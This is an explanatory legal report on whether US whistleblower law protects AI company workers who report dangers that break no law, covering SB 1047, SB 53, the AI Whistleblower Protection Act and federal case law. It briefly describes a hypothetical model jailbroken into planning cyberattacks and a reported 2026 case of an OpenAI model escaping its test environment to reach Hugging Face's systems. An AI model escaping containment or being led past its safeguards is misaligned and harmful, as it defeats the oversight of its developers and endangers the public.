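# Defining protected disclosures of AI danger without requiring a legal violation

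## Why can an AI worker be punished for reporting a danger that breaks no law?

Whistleblower protection law forbids employers to punish workers for passing on certain kinds of information. In the United States, most of this law protects private-sector workers who report that someone has broken a law. It usually doesn't protect workers who report a dangerous but legal practice. This limit matters at companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) because US law still has few rules about how dangerous such a model may be when a company releases it. A safety researcher there could learn of a serious danger to the public and be unable to name a law that the company has broken.

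Since 2024, legislators in California and in Congress have drafted definitions of danger that would cover that researcher. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. A disclosure is violation-based if its protection depends on the worker's belief that someone has broken a law or rule. It is danger-based if the law protects a report of a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. Retaliation means firing, demotion, threats or other punishment because of a disclosure.

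### How a retaliation claim works

Employment in nearly every US state, including California, is at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific law prohibits that reason. Unfairness alone therefore does not give a worker fired over an awkward safety memo a legal claim, and the worker needs a law that prohibits firing for that reason.

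No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress has instead passed statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as railroad safety and food processing, and states have added their own. Judges have also created an exception to at-will employment. Under it, an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established "public policy". Whistleblowing that serves public safety often qualifies, but the exception varies widely by state, and even a worker with a lawyer will often struggle to predict, before speaking up, whether a court will apply it.

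A worker who has suffered retaliation can sue the employer or, under some statutes, complain to a government agency. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, follows the usual order of proof. Under the enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the worker must first show that the protected activity was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Under the federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court if no final decision came within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages.

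All of this helps only a worker whose report counts as a protected disclosure. If it doesn't, the company can in principle admit that it fired the worker for the report and still win the case, unless a judge applies the public policy exception.

Any definition of a protected disclosure therefore has to settle four things: what a worker may report, which workers may report it, how sure they must be, and to whom they may report. California's general whistleblower provision, California Labor Code § 1102.5 (2026), or Section 1102.5 for short, settles them as follows:

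- **What:** a breach of a statute, whether state or federal, or of a rule or regulation at any level of government, local ones included.
- **Who:** an employee, in the public or the private sector.
- **How sure:** the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation. An employee who turns out to be wrong keeps the protection if the belief was reasonable.
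- **To whom:** a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body that is holding an inquiry.

A report is protected only if it satisfies all four parts. An employee who sends solid evidence of a crime to a newspaper is not protected, because the newspaper is not on the list of recipients. Drafters can also make one part broad and another narrow. For example, the Institute for Law & AI suggests that a legislature worried about trade secrets could protect reports about a broad class of dangers, but only if they go to a designated government office or hotline.

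### Where Section 1102.5 stops

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, so Section 1102.5 is the most important existing protection for their staff. The statute is strong in most respects, but it is weak on the first of the four parts because a worker who reports a danger has to connect it to a legal violation.

California law already covers one kind of danger. A workplace notice from CSU Dominguez Hills, a state university, says employees may report unsafe working conditions or practices, but only "with reference to employee safety or health". A model that could help someone attack a power grid endangers the public, but it probably would not count as an unsafe working condition for the person who tested it.

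Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe such a case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a new model that beats its competitors. A routine internal evaluation reveals that the model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that defeats its safeguards), will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees consider easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency. Bullock and Arnold think a resourceful prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, because some US criminal statutes are very broad. Before a disaster, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law and whether the employee is protected.

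The "reasonable cause" standard gives employees a little more protection, because they need not be right about the law and might argue that some broad criminal statute seemed to apply. But an engineer would then have to construct a legal theory before raising a technical concern, and risk their career on whether a judge finds that theory reasonable.

Law often trails technology by years. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. By the time courts had resolved the question, new services with slightly different technology had appeared. Lower courts initially found those legal, and the Supreme Court did not reverse them until 2005. Before then, an employee who wanted to report one of those services could not have known whether it was breaking the law.

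In a more recent case, in 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the risk and warned a government body.

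SB 53 has changed part of the answer since Bullock and Arnold wrote. According to AGORA's copy of the act, a frontier developer (a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations) may no longer make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that violates these requirements breaks the law, and the act preserves other employees' right to report such breaches under Section 1102.5.

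The gap is therefore narrower than it was in 2024. It now covers dangers that neither a statute nor the company's own framework rules out, so its size depends partly on how much each company chose to promise. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Bullock and Arnold warned that a whistleblower law limited to breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 is not that limited, because it also protects some disclosures based on danger. But an employee who can rely only on Section 1102.5 has less to report under a vague framework than under a strict one.

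### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The demand for danger-based protection grew out of a dispute about contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, risked losing nearly $2 million, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

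OpenAI quickly backed down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released most of them from the nondisparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The law had not required OpenAI to do this, and another company could still have written the same contract.

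On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They also argued that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the company. They thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it deals mainly with lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried them were "not yet regulated".

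The letter proposed commitments for companies, not a statute. It asked them to drop nondisparagement terms that cover risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who go public after other processes have failed. The risks it listed ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. A company can promise to tolerate criticism on all of those subjects, but a statute that lets workers sue needs a boundary that a judge can apply, which the letter did not offer.

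Legislators took up the complaint anyway. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened an analysis of SB 1047, the state's 2024 frontier AI bill, by quoting paragraphs from the letter. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's allegedly illegal nondisclosure agreements, and Grassley's office later cited his letter as background to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

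### Contracts that forbid disclosure

A definition of protected disclosure determines who can sue over a firing. It can also determine which reports a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) may not block, and the OpenAI episode shows why that matters. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower on public policy grounds. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the agreement can still deter people from reporting, because few want to find out in litigation whether their contract was valid.

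Some existing laws make exceptions to these agreements, but the exceptions tend to cover only suspected legal violations, as Section 1102.5 does. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, stops employers from using nondisparagement and separation agreements to keep workers from disclosing harassment, discrimination, or other workplace conduct that they have reason to believe is unlawful. That exception lets an evaluator talk about wage theft, but it does not cover a lawful decision to release a model that did badly on a bioweapons test.

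Trade secret law also distinguishes reports of lawbreaking from reports of lawful dangers. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". Test results and details of a model's capabilities may well be trade secrets, so an employee who attaches them to a report of a lawful danger could face a lawsuit that an employee who reports a crime would not.

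SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act both limit what contracts can do, but SB 53 prohibits the contract itself. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code bars a frontier developer from signing, adopting or enforcing any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that would keep a covered employee from making a disclosure that the section protects. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as the act defines them. A second clause bars contracts that would stop the same employees from making reports that section 1102.5 protects.

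The word "contract" in SB 53 improves on older law. Section 1102.5 uses the phrase "rule, regulation, or policy", and the Institute for Law & AI criticised an early draft of SB 53 for using the same phrase because it probably would not cover an NDA signed with one individual. The legislature fixed this only for covered employees, so colleagues who work on something else still have only the older wording.

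The federal bill would leave a worker's contract in place, but the worker's rights under the bill could not be "waived or altered by any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". The clause expressly includes agreements that would force a worker into private arbitration before seeking relief under the bill, which SB 53 does not mention. The bill also names former employees and contractors among its covered individuals, so the clause would help people who signed exit agreements like OpenAI's.

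Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the clause helps people who already know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute. A company could still legally hand out an intimidating NDA, and employees who believed it was enforceable would stay silent. They propose an outright ban on impeding disclosures, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which applies whether or not the agreement stopped anyone from reporting. SB 53 is closer to that model, since a contract can be unlawful before a covered employee makes any disclosure.

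Neither clause protects disclosures outside the definition it relies on. To count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, for instance, a danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If an NDA forbids an engineer to report a lawful danger to thirty people, SB 53 does not override that NDA. A narrow definition therefore limits a worker's protection against both retaliation and NDAs.

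### The three texts and their status

The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then convened an expert working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and it has been in force since January 2026. It is the only one of the three that a worker can rely on today.

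As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have enacted the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, either as a standalone bill or as part of the annual defense authorization bill. Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the Senate as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The House companion, H.R. 3460, was introduced the same day, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027 will lapse.

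## Which existing laws protect reports of danger, and how have courts read them?

In 1978, Congress passed a law protecting federal employees who report dangers, and judges have been deciding since then which warnings qualify. SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act both borrow their key phrase from that law, so the cases decided under it are the best available guide to how a judge might treat a warning about an AI model.

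### The federal standard

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened the 1978 rules. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(8), a federal agency may not punish an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of a law, rule or regulation. The same protection covers evidence that officials have abused their authority, wasted a great deal of public money or been guilty of gross mismanagement. It also covers evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who reports such a danger therefore does not have to name a law that anyone has broken.

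According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the act allows an employee to report to any audience, including the press, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* that an agency's own regulation does not count as a statutory prohibition.

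The act is much more restrictive about who may make the report. It covers most civil servants in the executive branch, but not employees of the FBI, the intelligence agencies or government contractors. It would usually protect an engineer who tests AI models at a civilian agency, but not one who runs the same tests at a private company.

41 U.S.C. § 4712 protects employees of federal contractors and grantees who report wrongdoing, which it defines using the same phrase about danger, among others. The Congressional Research Service notes that 10 U.S.C. § 4701 gives similar rights to employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. Any AI company that sells to a federal agency is a contractor, so these statutes may already protect some of its staff when they report a danger that breaks no law.

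The scope of that protection is unclear. Section 4712 covers a report of lawbreaking only if the violation relates to a federal contract or grant, but it does not require that connection for a report of danger. An employee could therefore argue that a serious danger from any of the company's models qualifies, even a model that no agency uses. The company would probably reply that Congress wrote the statute to police federal spending. The statute also limits who can receive a protected report, allowing members of Congress, among others, but not journalists.

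The Energy Department has a regulation for its contractors, which run most of the national laboratories. As the Department of Energy (2025) explained in a whistleblower case, the regulation protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. It also protects some employees who refuse to take part in work they reasonably fear could seriously injure them or others, if they first ask the contractor to correct the problem.

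### Chambers v. Department of the Interior

The leading case on the phrase is about police staffing. Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that the force had too few officers and that the shortage put the public at risk. The *Post* published its article on December 2, and within three days her supervisor restricted her contact with the press and put her on leave. The Interior Department fired her in July 2004.

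Chambers appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. The board upheld her dismissal in 2006. It treated her statements as a policy disagreement and held that the law protects such a disagreement only when reasonable people could not debate whether the policy was legitimate.

The Federal Circuit rejected the board's test in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The board had taken it from a case about gross mismanagement, but Congress had listed danger separately. The judges wrote that Chambers disagreed with a policy decision but might also have revealed a danger that resulted from it. Under the board's test, an agency could have defeated most reports of danger by showing that its decision was debatable. Congress adopted a similar distinction in 2012, when it excluded communications about lawful policy decisions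 from the act unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal a danger or another listed kind of wrongdoing.

The court also set out three factors for judging a danger. The likelihood and timing of the harm affect whether the danger is "specific", and the seriousness of the consequences affects whether it is "substantial".

The case went back to the board, whose two members disagreed about whether any of Chambers's statements qualified, and then returned to the court. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that one statement in the article qualified. Chambers had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. Accidents are a serious danger, they had already increased, and Chambers had identified the cause. Her experience in public safety helped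 show that her belief was reasonable.

Chambers's statement that she had asked for $8 million more did not qualify for protection. She argued that it was part of her overall warning, since the lack of money caused the lack of officers, but the judges held that the figure revealed no danger to public safety. They did not decide whether the law covered her vaguer remark that the force no longer had enough officers to protect Washington's green spaces.

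The court threw out the charge based on the parkway statement and told the board to reconsider the dismissal. The department could still have won by proving it would have fired her anyway for unrelated misconduct. In January 2011 the board ordered the department to reinstate her, six and a half years after it had fired her.

### Dangers too remote to count

A 1978 Senate report, which the court quoted in its first *Chambers* opinion, gives examples of protected and unprotected disclosures. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment is not.

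Later decisions set similar limits. In *Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1997), the board refused to protect the disclosure of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involved no particular person, place or thing. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that a danger that might only arise in the future was too speculative to qualify.

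The Federal Circuit does not seem to apply the *Herman* rule literally. A literal reading would exclude most useful warnings, because people usually want to hear about a danger before it hurts anyone. In 2010 the court reviewed the cases that employees had won and found that each involved specific evidence of past harm or of "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm".

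Some of those employees were already ill. One reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and was exposing other workers to similar hazards. Others warned of harm that had not yet happened. A designer of body armor for soldiers reported that real anti-personnel mines greatly exceeded the threat the Army had asked him to design for, and the board protected his complaint. In *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008), an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a proposal to hand safety management to people without the right education and experience. The employee's allegations were detailed enough that the board had to hear the case, even though the agency had only proposed the change.

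### How a warning about an AI model would fare

Parts of this case law apply to AI fairly easily. A worker would not need to predict a catastrophe, since Chambers won based on a rise in accidents on one road. If a judge followed the 2008 opinion, a company could not defeat a claim merely by showing that reasonable people disagreed about whether to release the model.

A complaint that the company neglects safety would probably fail, like the EPA employee's complaint in the Senate report. A worker would do much better with a warning that names the model, describes the test it failed, explains why the planned safeguard won't prevent the same failure, and gives the release date.

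The board protected the designer's warning even though the body armor was harmless until an enemy laid a mine. An AI evaluator could cite that decision against a company that argues its model is harmless until a criminal misuses it. The analogy is imperfect, because the Army knew its soldiers would encounter mines, while the evaluator may have little evidence of how many people would try to misuse a new capability.

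The phrase "health or safety" also limits which dangers qualify. A cyberattack that only cost companies money would probably not qualify, however large the loss, but one that shut down a hospital or a power grid probably would.

The cases give much less support to reports of unlikely disasters. Suppose an evaluator has good grounds to estimate a 1% chance that releasing a model will lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is ten expected deaths, which may well be more than the shortage of officers on the parkway caused. But the Federal Circuit wrote in 2008 that a disclosure should not be protected if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and most people would call a 1% chance improbable. The court treats severity as a factor, but neither *Chambers* opinion settles whether greater severity can make up for a lower probability.

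The evaluator's best reply is probably the reactor example. An inadequate cooling system may do no harm for years unless something else goes wrong, yet the Senate committee thought the engineer who reported it should be protected. This suggests that a precise account of a defect can be enough even when an accident is unlikely, at least if the accident would be very bad. But this is only an argument by analogy, and a worker who relied on it would be taking a risk.

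The court also gives more weight to harm in the near future, which favors a warning about a model the company plans to release next week. This weighting counts against a researcher who warns that the company's current methods will produce an uncontrollable system in several years, even if the best time to change those methods is now.

It also helped Chambers that the danger she described was familiar. Most people accept that fewer traffic patrols can mean more accidents, and her own supervisor acknowledged that staffing could affect traffic safety. The other successful cases involved physical hazards such as toxic missile residue. A judge assessing a warning about AI-assisted bioweapons would have no comparable accident record and would have to rely on test results and expert opinion. But some AI dangers are becoming less novel. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached Hugging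 Face's systems in 2026, so a worker who warns of another escape can at least point to that one.

### Private-sector laws in New York, Illinois and the railroads

New York, Illinois and Maine all protect private-sector workers who report a danger that involves no legal violation, though commentators sometimes describe New York as the only state that does. Illinois has had protection similar to New York's since January 1, 2025, and Maine's Whistleblowers' Protection Act covers reports of conditions or practices that put anyone's health or safety at risk.

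New York's Labor Law § 740 has unusually broad coverage. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), a bill to expand the statute, reprints the current text. The current law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report an employer's activity, policy or practice to a supervisor or a public body. The worker must reasonably believe that the activity either breaks a law, rule or regulation or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

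Until January 2022, New York's Section 740 generally required a legal violation that itself created such a danger. A private engineer in New York can now report a lawful danger under Section 740. In a reversal of the federal pattern, a state employee cannot do the same under the state's civil service law, which still requires a violation.

Unlike the federal act, Section 740 requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem, before going to a public body. The worker can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. An evaluator whose managers had read the bad test results and decided to release the model anyway could probably use the last of these exceptions.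 An evaluator who had just discovered the problem would usually have to raise it internally first.

A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement and lost pay, and it can add punitive damages if the employer acted willfully or maliciously.

Until a 2025 amendment, the Illinois Whistleblower Act protected only reports of legal violations. It now also protects employees who believe in good faith that an employer's activity, policy or practice poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, and who report it to a public body or to a supervisor or officer of the company. Neither the Illinois act nor Section 740 protects a report made directly to the press, so neither would have covered what Chambers told the *Washington Post*.

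Judges in both states, and California judges interpreting SB 53, may find the Federal Circuit's decisions persuasive but do not have to follow them on state law. A state court could therefore be more or less receptive than the Federal Circuit to a warning about an unlikely disaster.

The federal railroad statute, 49 U.S.C. § 20109, protects a railroad employee who reports a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith, and it does not require the hazard to be "substantial" or "specific". It requires much more of employees who refuse to work because of a hazard. Among other things, a reasonable person would have to see an imminent danger of death or serious injury and have no time to eliminate the danger another way.

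Legislators could apply the same reasoning to AI, since a report burdens a company much less than a refusal to work. The wording would be harder to transfer, because railroad workers and judges can recognize a hazardous condition from a long record of accidents, while AI researchers still disagree about which model behaviors are hazardous. With wording that simple, the judge would have to settle that disagreement in each case.

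### Whistleblower clauses in the new frontier AI laws

New York and Illinois have both followed California in regulating frontier AI developers, but they treat whistleblowers differently.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no whistleblower clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original law had a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers, and that the amendment signed on March 27, 2026 removed it. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped the protections in an earlier amendment to the bill. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

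The amended RAISE Act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so AI workers in New York can still use Section 740. The danger they report need not amount to a "catastrophic risk", a term the act defines the same way SB 53 does. But they lack measures designed for frontier developers, such as an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows SB 53 and protects only covered employees, whom it defines the same way. They may report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk.

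For reports of danger, this clause is narrower than the general Illinois Whistleblower Act, which does not require a catastrophic risk and is not limited to safety staff. Section 20 states that it does not limit the general act, so workers keep the broader protection. The clause also bars contracts that would prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and it requires companies to notify those employees of their rights. Large developers must also accept anonymous internal reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

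It is not clear, however, how a worker would enforce Section 20. The Illinois AI act creates no private right of action, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation. A covered employee who lost their job over a report would probably have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act instead.

In Illinois, the general law protects some reports of danger that the AI law leaves out. California's Section 1102.5 has no equivalent protection. If an engineer outside the safety team at a California company reports a danger to the public that violates no law, neither that section nor SB 53's danger clause protects the report.

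## What danger did SB 1047 cover, and how did its wording change on the way to SB 53?

SB 1047 would have protected that engineer if the danger was grave enough and the report went to the right state office. Both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in August 2024. Under it, a developer could not have stopped an employee from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliated afterwards. The employee would have needed "reasonable cause to believe" that the information indicated either that the developer had broken the bill's safety requirements or that an AI model "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm".

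The clause applied to a report of such a risk "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The bill's safety requirements applied only to a "covered model", which until 2027 meant a model that had taken more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, or an expensive fine-tuned version of one. The clause expressly included reports about other AI models too. But the employer still had to be a developer of a covered model, or that developer's contractor or subcontractor. The clause would therefore have helped someone who reported a small model at a large AI company, but not someone who did the same at a startup that had never trained a large one.

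### How much the danger clause added

SB 1047 would also have made it illegal to create many of these dangers. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An employee who reported that risk in a released covered model would therefore usually have been reporting a violation too.

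The danger clause mattered more in other situations. A covered model might look dangerous during training or testing, before the ban applied. A model might be too small to be covered. Or a developer might have a federal contract whose terms strictly conflicted with the safety requirements, which the bill then waived to the extent of the conflict.

SB 53 does not ban releasing a dangerous model. It mostly requires transparency, and it lets each large developer write its own safety framework. More workers therefore have to rely on its danger clause alone for protection, so a narrow definition of danger leaves more of them unprotected than it would have under SB 1047.

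### What counted as critical harm

The legislature listed four kinds of critical harm. In each case, a covered model or a derivative of one had to cause the harm or materially enable it:

- mass casualties from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives "precise instructions" for;
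- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it (the crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The $500 million figure did not apply to weapons. If a radiological device contaminated a port but killed few people, the harm could have qualified only as a comparable grave harm, however much the cleanup cost. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", so an employee who feared twenty deaths would have had to guess whether that was enough. The damage in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example falls far short of $500 million, so an employee would have had to argue that the loss of infrastructure could cause mass casualties or a comparable grave harm.

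Three exclusions narrowed the definition further. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model contributed nothing material to that software's ability to cause the harm. Finally, it excluded harm that did not come from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a covered model or derivative.

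This definition fitted badly with the whistleblower clause, which let an employee report a model that was not covered. A harm was critical only if a covered model or its derivative had caused or enabled it. Read literally, an employee could therefore report a small model only if a large one also contributed to the harm, for example if someone used the small model to strip the large one's safeguards. The Legislative Counsel's digest at the front of the bill describes only reports about "the covered model". Judges usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, so a court might well have rejected the literal reading, but the bill was vetoed and no court had to decide.

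The bill left "unreasonable risk" undefined too. In negligence cases, judges often weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it. Under that approach, a judge could have protected an evaluator who reported a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, especially if a few weeks of extra work would have fixed the problem. The evaluator would have a much weaker claim under the federal cases on "substantial and specific danger."

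### The veto

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models for regulation. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He argued that any solution should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

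Newsom did not mention the whistleblower clause or the definition of critical harm. His complaint about model size hardly applied to the clause, which expressly included smaller models. He may still have disapproved of the clause, since he had to accept or reject the bill as a whole. He agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

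### What the Working Group recommended

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after the veto, published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. It observed that many existing whistleblower protections in the United States and the European Union focus on violations of the law, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September 2025. It noted that a company could take a clear risk and breach its own policy, for instance by releasing a model without following its safety protocol, and still break no law. It concluded that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range" of activities, perhaps drawing on "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity.

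This is fairly weak support for danger-based protection. The group said only that policymakers "may consider" broader protections, and its example is a company that breaks its own rules. A law based on that example would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, as Bullock and Arnold warned, and it wouldn't help a worker whose company had followed a bad policy.

SB 53's sponsors read the passage more generously. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly floor analysis, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the report "recommends strengthening whistleblower protections" and that SB 53 mirrored this recommendation. The report probably helped the bill politically, but it cannot be the source of the danger clause, because Wiener had put that clause in SB 53 in February, almost four months before the final report.

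### The drafts of SB 53

When Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, it only stated an intent to legislate on frontier models. The table shows how the definition of reportable danger changed after that, with SB 1047 for comparison.

| Text | What the worker must reasonably believe | Size of the harm | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | A model poses an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, $500 million in damage | Weapons capable of mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; comparable grave harms |
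| SB 53, February and March 2025 | The developer's activities pose a "critical risk" | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same types of weapon; any cyberattack; crimes with limited human intervention; a model evading control |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | The developer's activities pose a "catastrophic risk" | Unchanged, but from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Expert-level help with such weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention; a model evading control |
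| SB 53, September 5, 2025 | The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with such weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |

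### February: a number replaces "mass casualties"

The California Legislature's February 27 draft of SB 53 defined a critical risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) would result in the listed harm. Wiener had evidently started from SB 1047, since the draft's definition of "employee" still referred to "critical harm from covered models", two terms that SB 53 did not define.

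Several changes from SB 1047 would have made reporting easier. Workers no longer had to guess what "mass casualties" meant, and serious injuries counted towards the total. A cyberattack did not have to hit critical infrastructure to count. The draft listed loss of control as a danger in its own right, whereas under SB 1047 a worker would have had to show that the model's conduct amounted to a crime or a comparable grave harm. Because the definition covered any foundation model, the draft also avoided SB 1047's confusion over smaller models.

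Other changes made reporting harder. The money threshold doubled. The category for comparable harms disappeared, so a worker who reported an unforeseen danger would have had to fit it into one of the four listed kinds. The developer's activities also had to "result in" the harm, while SB 1047 required only that a model materially enable it. A company could have argued that a terrorist's decisions, rather than its own activities, would result in the deaths.

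The draft omitted SB 1047's statement that no violation was necessary, but this made little difference because an employee could report a critical risk on its own. Employees could also report false or misleading statements about how the developer managed such a risk.

The March 27 amendments kept the same wording. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee defended the protections, arguing that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without inside information and that the industry faced a "regulatory vacuum". No opponent had written to the committee in time for its hearing. The committee approved the bill 13–0, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, according to the Senate floor analysis.

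### July: the merger with transparency duties

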